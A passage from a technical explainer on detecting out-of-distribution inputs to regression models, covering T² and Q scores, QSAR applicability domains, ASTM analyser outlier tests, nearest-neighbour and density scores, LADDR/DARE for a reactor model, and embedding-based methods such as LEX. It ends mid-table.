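where tᵢ is the input's position along a direction, measured from the centre, and λᵢ is the variance of the training data along it. Q is the squared ordinary distance from the input to the nearest point that the kept directions can represent. It adds up the deviations in all the discarded directions without dividing by their small variances.

The input (2, 2) is on the diagonal, 2.83 from the centre. Its T² is 2.83² / 1.95, or 4.1, and its Q is 0. For (2, −2), the nearest point on the diagonal is the centre, so its T² is 0 and its Q is 2.83², or 8. A monitor that used only T² would rate (2, −2) as the most typical input possible.

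The table adds a third input, (5, 5), which keeps the usual relation but is far beyond the training data. The 99% limits for D², T² and Q assume normally distributed data.

| Input | Range check | D² (limit 9.2) | Leverage (limit 0.09) | T² (limit 6.6) | Q (limit 0.33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | Pass | 4.1 | 0.05 | 4.1 | 0 |
| (2, −2) | Pass | **160** | **1.63** | 0 | **8** |
| (5, 5) | **Fail** | **25.6** | **0.27** | **25.6** | 0 |

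The two scores also help with diagnosis. A high T² with a low Q suggests that the sensors still relate to each other as usual but the plant is running at an unusual level. A high Q means that a relation between the sensors no longer holds, perhaps because of a leak or a faulty sensor.

Q is especially important when the regression model uses only the components kept. Changes in the discarded directions don't affect such a model's output, so it gives the same normal-looking output for (2, −2) as for (0, 0), the average input.

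The result depends on how many directions the engineer keeps. If the engineer keeps both, T² equals D² and Q is always 0. Keeping too few puts ordinary variation into Q and raises its limit, which can hide small faults.

### Applicability domains in chemistry

Chemists use leverage to decide whether to trust a model's prediction for a molecule. A quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) model predicts a property of a molecule, such as its toxicity, from descriptors, which are numbers that describe the molecule's structure. Its applicability domain is the region of structures and responses in which its predictions have a given reliability.

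The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has five principles for validating these models, and the third is a defined applicability domain. *Predicting rejection of emerging contaminants through RO membrane filtration* describes the OECD guideline as counting only predictions inside the domain, not extrapolations, as reliable. The principle doesn't specify how to draw the boundary, and leverage is one of the most common methods.

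Researchers often display the result as a Williams plot, which shows each compound's leverage on the horizontal axis and its standardised residual on the vertical axis. The standardised residual is the difference between the measured and predicted values, divided by the typical size of that difference. *Computational prioritization of multi-target inhibitors*, which searches for compounds that block two enzymes, places a compound outside the domain if its leverage is above 3(p + 1)/n or its standardised residual is beyond ±3. Here p counts only the descriptors, so the leverage limit is the same as the 3p/n above, where p includes the constant. A model with six descriptors and 100 training compounds would have a leverage limit of 0.21.

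According to *Quantitative Structure-Activity Relationship Model for HCVNS5B inhibitors*, a training compound with high leverage strengthens the model, but the prediction for a new compound with high leverage is unreliable. A training compound far from the others strongly influences the fit, which is useful if its measurement is right. A high-leverage compound with a small residual is therefore not necessarily an outlier.

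Computing a residual requires a measured value, so only the leverage limit of the Williams plot can be applied to an untested compound. If most test compounds fall inside both limits, the model did well on those compounds, but this gives little evidence of how it will perform on new compounds outside the leverage limit.

Chemists also apply leverage to nonlinear models. *Quantitative structure–activity relationship to predict the anti-malarial activity* uses it with a neural network, as does the membrane study. In these cases, leverage still measures distance from the centre of the training compounds, but s × √(1 + h) no longer gives the standard error. The 3p/n limit is then only a rule of thumb, because nothing in the calculation shows that the network's errors start to grow at that point.

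### Outlier tests for infrared analysers

Oil refineries use infrared analysers to estimate fuel properties, such as octane number, during production. The analyser passes infrared light through a sample and records how much the sample absorbs at many wavelengths. A regression model then uses this spectrum to estimate the result that the standard laboratory test would give.

ASTM International, a standards organisation, prescribes outlier tests for these models in three documents:

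- ASTM's *Standard Practices for Infrared Multivariate Quantitative Analysis* (2017), or E1655, covers infrared models in general. ASTM reapproved this text in 2024, and it is the current edition.
- ASTM's *Standard Practice for Development and Validation of Multivariate Analyses* (2022), or D8321, covers building models for petroleum products. ASTM published the current edition in October 2025.
- ASTM's *Standard Practice for Validation of the Performance of Multivariate Online, At-Line, Field* (2025), or D6122, covers checking and running the analysers. This is the current edition, also from October 2025.

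A spectrum usually has more wavelengths than there are training samples, so the engineer first has to reduce it to a few components or select a few wavelengths. The 2022 edition of D8321 then treats a spectrum as an outlier if its leverage, which corresponds to T², is above that of the training samples, or if its spectral residual, which corresponds to Q, is large. The residual is the part of the spectrum that the model's components cannot reproduce. A large residual suggests that the fuel contains something absent from the training samples, such as a new additive.

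In the two-sensor example, the highest leverage among 100 training points would typically be about 0.11, close to the customary rule's limit of 0.09. A limit taken from the training samples can be too high if one of them is an outlier. ASTM also requires tests for outliers while the model is being built.

D6122 makes the tests mandatory, and its 2023 edition states that "Applicability cannot be assumed." The analyser's software tests every spectrum, and if a spectrum is an outlier, the result is invalid even if the predicted value is plausible. For continuous analysers, ASTM advises operators to test the instrument after six outliers in a row, where feasible, because the statistics cannot show whether the fuel, the model or the instrument is responsible.

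Leverage also sets the width of the interval around each result:

U = t × SEC × √(1 + h)

SEC, the standard error of calibration, measures the model's typical error on the training samples. The factor t comes from Student's t distribution and is close to 2 for a 95% interval with a large training set. The interval is based on the standard error formula from linear regression. The 2025 edition still derives it from SEC and leverage.

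Operators have to check that the interval is realistic. A newly installed analyser must first pass a test on at least 20 samples that were not used to build the model. The laboratory result must fall inside the interval for at least 17 of the first 20. If the intervals contain the true value 95% of the time and the samples are independent, an analyser has a 1.6% chance of failing. Outliers don't count towards the 20, so passing is evidence of accuracy only for spectra that pass the outlier tests.

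ASTM standard E1655 covers only linear methods. ASTM judges a modelling technique by whether users can validate the resulting model and whether the technique provides statistics that identify extrapolation. An ordinary neural network does not provide such statistics, so its developers would have to add them.

ASTM also advises against collecting training samples whose main constituents vary together, unless they always do so in the materials being analysed. In the two-sensor example, this would mean recording some states with one reading high and the other low, if such states are possible in normal operation. The model could then learn the effect of each sensor separately, and (2, −2) would no longer be an outlier.

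### Curves, clusters and holes

The Mahalanobis distance, leverage and T² all describe the training data by a centre and a spread in each direction, as if the data formed a single oval cloud. If the data have another shape, an impossible input can score as more typical than a real one.

Curved relationships are one such case. The heat produced in a motor's winding grows with the square of the current, whichever way the current flows. Suppose the training currents are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and heat equals current squared. The current determines the heat exactly, but their correlation is zero because heat is equally high at both ends. A valid reading at full current, (1, 1), has a D² of 8. A reading of full heat with no current, (0, 1), must be a fault, but its D² is only 5. Both values are below the limit of 9.2, so neither reading is flagged.

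In this example, an engineer who knows the physics can solve the problem by giving the monitor a third variable, heat minus current squared. This variable is always close to zero in training and equals 1 in the fault, so even a range check would catch the fault.

Clusters in the training data cause a similar problem. If a plant runs at 40 litres per second half the time and at 60 the other half, its flow has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A flow of 50, at which the plant has never run, has a D² of 0, while the two usual flows each have a D² of 1. With one variable, the 99% limit on D² is 6.6, so the monitor accepts any flow from about 24 to 76. If the clusters are known, engineers can compute a separate centre and covariance matrix for each and use the smallest of the resulting distances.

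An input in an empty region surrounded by training data can pass every check in this section. Some sensors report the angle of a rotating shaft as its cosine and sine, so all the training readings are on a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). If the shaft spends equal time at every angle, each real reading has a D² of 2. If the sensor loses its signal and both numbers drop to zero, D² is 0, the lowest possible value. The reading (0, 0) is also within both ranges and inside the convex hull. Principal components don't help either, because the data vary equally in every direction, so there is no low-variance direction to discard.

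ASTM calls an input in such a gap a "nearest neighbor distance inlier" and recommends testing for it when the training spectra are highly clustered. The test measures the distance from a new spectrum to the closest training spectra instead of to the centre of the training data. In the shaft example, the closest training reading to (0, 0) is one radius away, while a real reading usually has a training example very close by.

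## Scoring an input by its nearest training examples

A local score measures how far a new input is from the training examples closest to it, without using the centre or overall shape of the data, so it suits data that are curved or clustered or that contain holes. If the shaft sensor's training record contains 100 evenly spaced readings, a new valid reading is at most 0.031 from the nearest one, while the failed sensor's reading of (0, 0) is at a distance of 1.

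Local distance is also more directly related to error than distance from the centre. If the true output changes by at most T per unit of distance, and the model's output by at most M, then

error at the new input ≤ error at the nearest example + (T + M) × d

where d is the distance to that example. In the cooling plant, suppose the true temperature and the model's output both change by at most 0.5 °C for each litre per second. If the nearest example is 2 litres per second away and the model is off by 0.3 °C there, its error at the new input is at most 2.3 °C. Engineers can work out M from the model, but T is an assumption about the plant, and the bound fails if the temperature jumps somewhere between the two points.

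### Choosing the neighbours

The simplest local score is the distance to the nearest training example, but one bad reading in the training data can give later faulty inputs a low score. If the training data contain two readings of (0, 0) from times when the shaft sensor lost its signal, the next such failure gets a score of 0. The distance to the third-nearest example would still be 1. Engineers therefore often use the distance to the k-th nearest example, with k somewhat larger than the number of bad readings they expect to find close together. If k is too large, the monitor flags rare but valid states. For example, with k = 5 and only four start-ups in the training data, it would flag every start-up.

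Local density is a related score. It is either the number of training examples within a fixed radius or k divided by the volume needed to enclose the k nearest examples. Some methods, such as the local outlier factor, compare the density around the new input with the density around its neighbours. Suppose training flows are 0.01 litres per second apart near 40 litres per second and 1 apart near 60. A reading 0.5 litres per second from its nearest example is ordinary near 60 but very unusual near 40. By the bound above, the prediction near 40 could still be just as accurate, so relative density is better for finding faults than for estimating the model's error.

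None of these scores uses the model's known errors. In the earlier example where the cooling model was 20 °C off just after a valve changeover, a new changeover reading would be close to old ones and so look safe. CONFINE, a measure that *StaDRe and StaDRo* (2022) discusses, estimates reliability from the errors at neighbouring examples, which would expose this problem. But it does not account for distribution shift. The neighbours' errors are informative only if the neighbours are close, so a monitor also needs the distance.

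### The dissimilarity index

The distance between two inputs depends on how the variables are scaled. A difference in flow of 1 litre per second becomes 3.6 if flow is recorded in cubic metres per hour. A variable that has no effect on the output can also make an input look far from the training data. In *Predicting into unknown space?* (2020), Meyer and Pebesma introduced a dissimilarity index that addresses both problems. They designed it for environmental maps, where a model learns from measurements at some locations and predicts a value for every pixel.

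The calculation has four steps:

1. Standardise each variable and multiply it by its importance in the fitted model.
2. Find the distance from the new input to the nearest training example.
3. Divide it by the average distance between pairs of training examples.
4. Compare the result with a threshold obtained from cross-validation.

Cross-validation divides the training data into several folds and tests the model on each fold after fitting it to the others. To set the threshold, the engineer computes the index of every training example relative to the nearest example outside its fold. According to *waywiser* (2023), the threshold is the 75th percentile of these values plus 1.5 times the interquartile range (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles). Inputs with an index below the threshold make up the area of applicability, where Meyer and Pebesma assume the cross-validated error still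 holds.

Suppose a temperature model gives flow an importance of 1 and room humidity an importance of 0.1, and the average distance between training examples is 1.2. An input that differs from its nearest training example only in humidity, by two standard deviations, has an index of 0.2 / 1.2, or 0.17. The same difference in flow gives an index of 2 / 1.2, or 1.67. If the 25th and 75th percentiles of the training index values are 0.08 and 0.20, the threshold is 0.20 + 1.5 × 0.12, or 0.38, and the monitor rejects only the input with unusual flow.

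The weighting can also hide a fault. One of the three formulas that fitted the cooling plant almost equally well was 92 − 0.3 × flow, which gives pressure an importance of zero. When the pipe bursts and pressure falls to 2 bar at a flow of 55, this model's dissimilarity index stays close to zero because the training data contain many flows near 55. A variable's importance reflects how much the model uses it, and a model may ignore a variable only because it never varied independently in training.

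The choice of folds also affects the threshold. Meyer and Pebesma illustrate this with 500 training points clustered around 50 locations. With random folds, the nearest point outside a training point's fold is usually in the same cluster, so the training values, the threshold and the cross-validated error are all small. Keeping each cluster within one fold generally gives a larger area of applicability with a larger expected error. The error estimate is valid only for the area computed from the same folds. Readings in a plant log also cluster in time, so folds made of whole days are more realistic than random ones.

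Cross-validation does not give a valid error estimate for inputs very different from the training data, however the folds are chosen. *On the use of adversarial validation for quantifying dissimilarity* (2024) compares three cross-validation methods on 1,000 prediction tasks for each data set. Random folds underestimated the error when the prediction locations differed from the training samples, while methods designed for geographic data tended to overestimate it when the samples covered almost the whole area. All three methods underestimated the error when dissimilarity exceeded 90%.

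The index depends only on the nearest training example, so an isolated example counts as much as a dense group. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) adds the local data point density, the number of training points within the threshold distance of the input. Two inputs may both have an index of 0.3, but one may have a single training point in range and the other 40. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026) treats this density as a complementary diagnostic because it depends on a particular model's variable weights, which makes it less suitable for comparing models in general.

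The original index is still in use. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026) applies it to a 100-metre grid of the Carpathian Mountains to determine how far beyond its study area a forest model can be used. *waywiser* notes that prediction error often rises with the index, although this correlation doesn't guarantee a larger error at any single pixel.

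### Random cut forests

Random cut forests measure how isolated an input is without computing its distance to individual examples. Each tree repeatedly cuts the data in two until every example is alone. For each cut, it picks a variable at random, favouring those with a wide range, and cuts at a random value within that range. An input far from the rest is usually separated after few cuts. Adding it to the tree pushes all the examples below the cut that separates it one level deeper, and the total increase in their depth is the input's score.

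For example, suppose 100 training examples lie between 0 and 1 and the new input is 3. The first cut falls at random between 0 and 3, so it has a two-thirds chance of landing between 1 and 3 and separating the input from all 100 examples. A new input of 0.5 usually stays with nearby examples through many cuts and pushes only a few of them deeper into the tree. The forest averages the score over many trees.

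Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2021), in *Reduced Robust Random Cut Forest for out-of-Distribution Detection in Machine Learning Models*, reduce the memory this requires. They start with a small random sample and add another training example only if its score is above the average for the examples already kept. This discards most points in dense regions but keeps the outline of the data. They use the highest score among the kept examples as the alarm threshold.

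One test of the method used a simulated car whose neural network had learned to brake for a stationary obstacle 100 metres away, from initial speeds of 40 to 70 miles per hour. The car crashed when it started at 75 miles per hour, and also when the obstacle moved slowly towards it. The forest flagged both, but with the moving obstacle the score started below the threshold and rose as the car approached, because the early readings were almost the same as in training.

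### LADDR, a supervisor for a nuclear plant model

Chen, Bao and Dinh developed a local score called Laplacian distributed decay for reliability (LADDR) in *Dynamic Model Agnostic Reliability Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models* (2023). They intend it as a "data supervisor" that runs beside a model in a plant's instrumentation and control system and accepts or rejects each prediction. LADDR applies to any model whose output depends only on the current input.

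Their starting point is that engineers find it hard to say how large an abstract distance must be before an input counts as out-of-distribution. LADDR therefore asks the user for a distance in the variable's own units. The score is 1 at a training example and decays exponentially to 0.2 at the radius the user has chosen:

score = 0.2^(d / r)

Here d is the distance to the nearest training example and r is the radius. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a training example lies at 0.5 on a scaled variable and r is 0.18. The score is 0.64 at d = 0.05, 0.2 at d = 0.18 and 0.04 at d = 0.36. A cut-off score of 0.5 corresponds to a distance of about 0.078, well inside the radius.

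The LADDR equations in the 2023 paper, implemented as written, give a score of 0.04 at the radius instead of the intended 0.2, because they combine a factor of 2 in the exponent with a scale based on the radius. *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formulas but replaces the radius with the full width, which is twice as large, and this gives 0.2.

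With several variables, each has its own radius:

score = 0.2^√( (d₁/r₁)² + (d₂/r₂)² + … )

This score resembles the Mahalanobis distance, but it measures distance from the nearest training example instead of the centre of the training data, and the user chooses the scales instead of calculating them from the data.

The choice of radius can decide whether the monitor accepts a reading. The leaking plant described earlier has a flow of 50 and a pressure of 5.7 bar. Suppose the nearest training example has the same flow and a pressure of 5.9 bar. With a pressure radius of 0.5 bar, the score is 0.53, which passes a cut-off of 0.5, so the monitor accepts the reading. With a radius of 0.4 bar, the score falls to 0.45 and the monitor rejects it.

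The score is therefore not a probability that the prediction is correct, and it can change even when the model, the data and the plant stay the same. When the score uses only the nearest example, the exponential also has no effect on which inputs look most remote, so a cut-off of 0.5 with a radius of 0.18 is equivalent to a distance limit of 0.078.

### The fuel-temperature test

Chen and colleagues tested LADDR on simulations of the Experimental Breeder Reactor II, in which two pumps circulate liquid sodium through the core. In the simulations, one pump loses speed and a control system speeds up the other to compensate. Operators generally cannot measure the fuel temperature directly because the fuel bundle obstructs the sensors. A neural network instead estimates the peak temperature at the centre of the fuel from the total flow and the temperature in the upper plenum, a chamber above the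 core.

A prediction counted as correct if it was within 10 °C of the simulated temperature. The team used a poor network so that there would be many errors for LADDR to detect, and set the cut-off at 0.5, a value they call arbitrary. They report three metrics. The last column shows their values for the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, with 15 missed errors and 45 false alarms.

| Metric | Calculation | Earlier example |
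|---|---|---|
| Peril | Missed errors / accepted predictions | 15 / 920 = 1.6% |
| Degradation | False alarms / correct predictions | 45 / 950 = 4.7% |
| Ineptitude | Missed errors and false alarms / all predictions | 60 / 1,000 = 6% |

The familiar transients came from the same set as the training data. In that set, the failing pump kept at least 51.6% of its normal speed, while in the unseen scenario its speed fell to between 0 and 38.7% of normal.

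| Result | Familiar transients | Unseen scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions tested | 19,475 | 14,535 |
| Wrong before filtering | 24% | 27% |
| Wrong among those accepted (peril) | 4.4% | 5.5% |
| Rejected | 26% | 50% |
| Correct predictions lost (degradation) | 6.3% | 35.5% |
| Ineptitude | 8.0% | 28.8% |

LADDR greatly reduced the share of wrong predictions that reached the control system, even in the unseen scenario. But in that scenario it rejected 3,783 correct predictions to catch 3,487 wrong ones. Accepting every prediction would have given an ineptitude of 26.7%, slightly better than LADDR's 28.8%. The filter is still worthwhile if acting on a wrong fuel temperature does much more harm than using a fallback, but the system would have to use the fallback half the time.

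### When the prediction is part of the score

LADDR's distance in this test covers the network's two inputs and the quantity it predicts, fuel temperature. Shorthill and colleagues describe the procedure explicitly for LADDR's successor, Data Auditing for Reliability Evaluation (DARE). DARE combines the new input with the network's prediction and compares the pair with training examples whose temperatures are known.

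In one example, the plenum temperature is 520 °C and the flow is 350 kg per second. The training data contain many similar inputs, so a score based on the inputs alone would be between 0.75 and 1. If the network predicts a fuel temperature of 690 °C, a score that also includes this prediction is 0, because the training data contain that fuel temperature only at much lower flows and higher plenum temperatures.

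This part of the score checks the network's output rather than the novelty of the input. It can catch a badly fitted network even in the middle of its training data, which helps explain why LADDR performed so well on familiar transients. When Chen and colleagues tuned the widths for different goals, only the width for fuel temperature changed, while those for flow and plenum temperature stayed the same. A normalised width of 0.064 gave no peril and 10.5% degradation, while 0.113 gave 11.6% peril and no degradation.

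DARE also averages the score over several nearby training examples, so one isolated example is no longer enough for a high score. With three examples, one exact match and two remote ones give (1 + 0 + 0) / 3, or 0.33, which is below a cut-off of 0.5. The full formula multiplies this average by the model's accuracy in training, but Shorthill and colleagues set that factor to 1 in their tests. They implemented four other decay curves and found none better in preliminary tests.

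DARE accepted no wrong predictions in tests on three sets of 510,000 predictions each. The tests used widths of 20 °C for both temperatures and 20 kg per second for flow.

| Transients | Wrong before filtering | Rejected | Correct predictions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 15.7% | 24.8% | 10.8% |
| Hotter fuel | 21.3% | 68.4% | 59.9% |
| Colder fuel | 23.8% | 58.8% | 46.0% |

The loss for hotter fuel differs from the 68.4% that Shorthill and colleagues report because they count every rejected prediction in that set as correct. Their figures for the unfiltered network include 108,590 wrong predictions, all of which DARE rejected.

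The strict cut-off helps explain why no errors were accepted. A width of 20 °C means a radius of 10 °C, so a cut-off of 0.5 requires at least one training example within about 4.3 °C of the predicted fuel temperature and similarly close in plenum temperature and flow. For an accepted prediction to be more than 10 °C wrong, the true fuel temperature would have to differ from that example's by more than 5.7 °C, even though the two states are nearly identical. This is unlikely in a smooth simulation.

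The score might miss more errors in a real reactor, because the training and test temperatures both come from the same simulation. If real fuel ran 12 °C hotter than simulated at the same flow and plenum temperature, a network that reproduced the simulation perfectly would get a high score while every prediction was 12 °C too low. This is a concept shift, and adding the prediction to the score does not reveal it, because the prediction agrees with training examples that have the same error.

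Tuning also leaves little margin for new transients. Shorthill and colleagues found widths that rejected every wrong prediction on one data set, but the same widths accepted some wrong predictions on another. They recommend using engineering judgement to set narrower widths, accepting that this will probably reject more correct predictions. In their view, a correct prediction that cannot be traced to training data may be a coincidence.

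That argument is weaker when there is a sound reason to trust a model's extrapolation. A quadratic fitted to points on y = x² between 0 and 1 correctly returns 9 at x = 3, but LADDR would reject that prediction with any radius suited to the data. Shorthill and colleagues acknowledge that DARE would severely restrict physics-informed models, which learn from physical equations as well as examples.

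Later work has done more to change the distance calculation than to add evidence. *Investigating the Reliability of Machine Learning Predictions* (Manavi, Chen and Paglioni, 2024) proposes using each variable's variance to set the scale. On *DARE*, the software's page at Idaho National Laboratory, Chen and Bao describe the software as being in an alpha phase and tested on only two types of neural network.

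### Many variables and many examples

Chen and colleagues tested LADDR only in three dimensions and planned to try it in more, since many training sets have ten or more variables. The same difference in each variable gives a lower score as variables are added. If an input differs from its nearest training example by a fifth of the radius in every variable, its score is 0.57 with three variables, 0.36 with ten and 0.04 with a hundred. To keep the score the same, the user would have to widen each radius in proportion to the square root of the number of variables, which also makes the monitor less sensitive to a fault in any one of them.

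In high dimensions, an input's distances to different training examples become nearly equal, a more general problem that wider radii do not solve. For two inputs with n independent, standardised and normally distributed variables, the average squared distance is 2n, because each variable contributes 2 on average. With 1,000 variables, the typical distance from an ordinary input to a training example is √2,000, or 44.7, and these distances have a standard deviation of only about 0.9. Among 1,000 training examples, the nearest would be about 42 away and the farthest about 48, so being the nearest is little evidence of similarity.

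Suppose one sensor fails and reads five standard deviations above its average. Its contribution to the average squared distance rises from 2 to 26. With two sensors, the typical distance rises from 2 to 5.3, which is easy to detect. With 1,000 sensors, it rises from 44.7 to 45.0, an increase smaller than the ordinary variation between examples. A range check on that sensor would catch the fault in either case.

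Readings from real sensors are rarely independent. If 1,000 readings depend mainly on three underlying quantities, such as flow, pressure and power, the data behave more like three-dimensional data, and distances still separate near examples from far ones fairly well. Engineers can reduce the readings to a few principal components before computing the distance, but they then also need the Q score.

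Covering the input space also takes far more data as variables are added. Shorthill and colleagues suggest that DARE's width could set the maximum spacing between training examples. If the width is a tenth of each variable's range, a grid with ten values per variable needs 1,000 examples for three variables and 10 billion for ten. Many of those combinations may be physically impossible, so a real plant would need fewer examples, but a local score can't support predictions in any region that the engineers leave without examples.

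A local score also needs access to the training data while the system runs. DARE's 125 training transients, with 2,000 time steps each, make 250,000 examples. With three variables at four bytes each, these take only 3 MB. Ten million examples from 1,000 sensors would take 40 GB, and a direct search would calculate 10 billion differences for every prediction. Search trees can skip most of these calculations when the inputs have few dimensions, but help little when they have many. Approximate searches are faster but may miss the nearest example and raise a false alarm. Thinning the data, as Vardhan and Sztipanovits do, saves memory and time, but a monitor that counts neighbours would then underestimate the evidence in the regions that had the most examples.

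## Distance in the features a network has learned

Distances computed from raw readings can cause false alarms because they include variables that the model does not use. If the cooling plant also records room humidity and that sensor reads six standard deviations too high, the Mahalanobis distance triggers an alarm, even though the temperature estimate is as accurate as before. Raw distances can also miss impossible combinations, such as full heat with no current in the motor example, unless an engineer adds a variable that captures the relation.

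During training, a neural network learns to combine its inputs into variables that are useful for prediction. Each inner layer combines the outputs of the previous layer, and the numbers in one of these layers form the input's embedding. An irrelevant reading, such as humidity, tends to have little influence on the embedding, while a combination that matters may be represented by its own number. But training can also remove differences that a monitor needs.

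### From embeddings to a score

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Pass every training input through the frozen network and record its embedding.
2. Fit a distribution to the embeddings, either a single Gaussian with one centre and one covariance matrix, or a mixture of several.
3. Set a limit using the scores of inputs kept out of training.
4. Compute each new input's embedding and then its distance from the centre, or its density under the mixture.

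The density under a Gaussian mixture is

p(e) = the sum of πₖ × N(e; μₖ, Σₖ) over all clusters k

where e is the embedding, N is the normal density, and πₖ, μₖ and Σₖ are the cluster's share of the data, its centre and its covariance matrix. Unlike a single Gaussian, a mixture gives a low density to inputs in the gap between clusters. Suppose the embedding is a single number and the training examples form two equal clusters, centred on 0 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. At 5, the mixture's density is more than 100,000 times lower than at either cluster's centre.

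*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) argues for treating such scores as a sign of missing knowledge, because adding a remote input to the training data would lower its distance and raise its density. This argument depends on the embedding keeping new inputs apart from old ones.

In *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks Using Distance to Modelled Embedding*, Sjögren and Trygg (2021) use a score that corresponds to Q. They find the directions that account for 99% of the variance of the training embeddings and measure how far a new embedding is from the plane spanned by those directions. They set the limit at a percentile of the same distance on validation examples, so the embeddings need not be normally distributed.

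In one test, a network had learned to classify photographs of clothing that included no shoes. Most distance scores separated shoes from the familiar clothes well, with an area under the precision–recall curve above 0.95, where 1 is perfect. For handwritten digits the area was only 0.61 to 0.73, although a digit looks less like a shirt than a shoe does. Embedding distance depends on what the network learned to distinguish, which may not match a person's idea of similarity. The choice of layer also matters, since in tests on colour photographs the second-to-last block of layers gave better median results than the last. All the networks tested were classifiers, so the results may not carry over to regression.

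### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it into a smaller set of numbers. The monitor's score is the distance between the input and the reproduction. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes the underlying assumption that familiar inputs lie on or near a surface with fewer dimensions than the input. An autoencoder that has learned this surface reproduces inputs on it accurately and other inputs poorly.

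An autoencoder could detect the shaft sensor failure that principal components missed. The sensor's valid readings form a circle, so each can be described by its angle alone. An ideal autoencoder would convert each reading into an angle and back, so it could only return points on the circle. When the sensor fails and reads (0, 0), the autoencoder's output would differ from the reading by a full radius.

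Reconstruction error can still miss inputs that are far from the training data along the surface. An autoencoder with no non-linear steps, fitted by least squares, finds the same directions as principal component analysis, so its squared error is the Q score. In the two-sensor example, it would reproduce (5, 5) perfectly, although both readings are far beyond the training range. One method that Hodge and colleagues describe also fits a Gaussian mixture to the compressed numbers, and such an input would have a low density under that mixture.

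An autoencoder is also separate from the regression model, and Sjögren and Trygg point out that a separate detector adds computation and may not capture the variation that makes the prediction fail. An autoencoder trained on the plant's log would have to reproduce humidity as well as flow, so a humidity fault could again cause a false alarm.

### LEX, an error margin for processor forecasts

A distance score alone doesn't show how wrong the prediction might be. In *XAI-Driven Confidence Estimation for OOD-Resilient Runtime Prediction*, Sanad, Sikal and colleagues (2026) attach an error margin to each cluster of embeddings. Their method, Lightweight Runtime EXplainability (LEX), runs alongside a network that forecasts how many instructions a processor will complete per second. Software can use such forecasts to adjust a processor's voltage and frequency.

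The network's input is a window of five consecutive readings, taken every 100 milliseconds, from hardware counters that track events such as branches and cache misses. The team collected about 219,000 windows from standard test applications on an Intel processor with both fast performance cores and lower-power efficiency cores. They first measured the network's percentage error in two ways.

| Test | Mean error | 90th percentile | Largest errors |
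|---|---|---|---|
| Random split, 70% training and 30% test, repeated 50 times | 0.4% | 0.7% | about 24% |
| One of 16 applications left out of training each time | 0.9% | 2.3% | about 26% |

The random split overestimates the network's performance because neighbouring windows share four of their five time steps, so the training data contains near-copies of many test windows. Leaving out a whole application gives a better estimate of how the network would perform on a new program.

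Sanad and colleagues then compared the counters from the worst 1% of test windows in a random split, those with errors above 2.2%, with the counters from the other windows. Every counter was distributed differently in the two groups, but the distributions overlapped so much that no threshold on a single counter could separate the groups. They concluded that a monitor has to use the counters jointly.

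LEX takes embeddings from the first two layers of the forecasting network and fits a mixture of 128 Gaussians to them, each representing a cluster. For each cluster, it stores the error that 90% of the cluster's training windows stayed below. LEX then finds the most probable cluster for a new input and uses that cluster's stored error as the margin on either side of the forecast. If the forecast is 2 billion instructions per second and the margin is 3%, the interval runs from 1.94 to 2.06 billion.

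The first test used performance cores and left out one application at a time. LEX's margins averaged 2.87%, and 96% of forecasts were within them. Using the largest training error as the same margin for every input raised coverage to 99%, but that margin was 20.28%. Using the 90th percentile of training errors instead covered only 47% of forecasts.

Sanad and colleagues describe LEX's bounds as about 17% tighter than the global ones. This figure appears to be the difference in percentage points between the global maximum margin (20.28%) and LEX's average margin (2.87%). In relative terms, LEX's average margin is 86% smaller than the global maximum.

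The global maximum is a weak baseline, because a single bad training window can inflate it. A moderate constant margin might do almost as well as LEX. When Sanad and colleagues left out one application at a time on both kinds of core, the 90th percentile of the errors was 2.3%, so a constant margin of 2.3% would have contained roughly 90% of forecasts. LEX contained 92% on average in that setting. The comparison is rough, since the two percentages may weight applications differently. Engineers could obtain such a margin by cross-validation, but Sanad and colleagues did not test one.

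Unlike a constant margin, LEX gives a warning that varies over time. In a recording of one application, the network's error in one phase was about ten times its error in the phase before, and LEX's margin widened accordingly. LEX also performed well on a different suite of applications. Its margins contained 95% of forecasts on performance cores, with a mean margin of 3.65%, and 93% on both kinds of core, with a mean margin of 2.49%.

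These averages hide some failures. With efficiency cores included, LEX's intervals contained the true speed for fewer than half of the forecasts on some applications, such as *canneal*, which simulates part of chip design. Sanad and colleagues report similar behaviour for *namd*, an application from the second suite.

### Why LEX needs a density limit

LEX chooses a cluster using probabilities that always add up to 1, so they show which cluster fits best but not whether any cluster fits well.

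In the example with clusters at 0 and 10, suppose the table gives a margin of 6% for the first cluster and 0.5% for the second. A new input with an embedding of 25 is 15 standard deviations from the nearer centre. The second cluster's probability is 1 to within about 10⁻⁸⁷, so LEX assigns its smallest margin, 0.5%, to an input unlike anything in training. LEX does not check the mixture's density, which is about 3 × 10⁻⁵⁰ at 25, compared with 0.2 at a cluster's centre.

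If the clusters have different spreads, a very distant input is assigned to the cluster that is widest in its direction. That cluster might have a large margin, but the method doesn't ensure it. LEX assigns an infinite margin only when a cluster contains no training windows.

Engineers could close the gap by checking the density before looking up the margin, for example by rejecting any input with a density below that of 99.9% of the calibration set. They could also limit the squared Mahalanobis distance to the chosen cluster's centre. That squared distance is 225 here, while the usual 99% limit for one variable is 6.6. Either check works only if an unfamiliar input also has an unfamiliar embedding.

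### Feature collapse

Feature collapse occurs when a network gives novel inputs nearly the same embeddings as familiar ones. It could hide the burst pipe in the cooling plant, as importance weights did in the dissimilarity index. If the embedding depends only on flow, a burst has the same embedding as a normal reading at the same flow, so no score computed from the embedding can detect it. The Mahalanobis distance on the raw readings would detect it easily.

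In materials science, Yu and colleagues investigated whether their 15 detectors failed because of collapse or because the detectors were poor. The best detector averaged an AUROC of 0.531. AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, on embeddings labelled as familiar or OOD. These labels give a probe an advantage over a real monitor, which has none, so if even a probe fails, the embedding probably contains little usable information about the shift.

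| Property the network predicts | Mean AUROC of linear probe | Mean AUROC of the 15 detectors |
|---|---|---|
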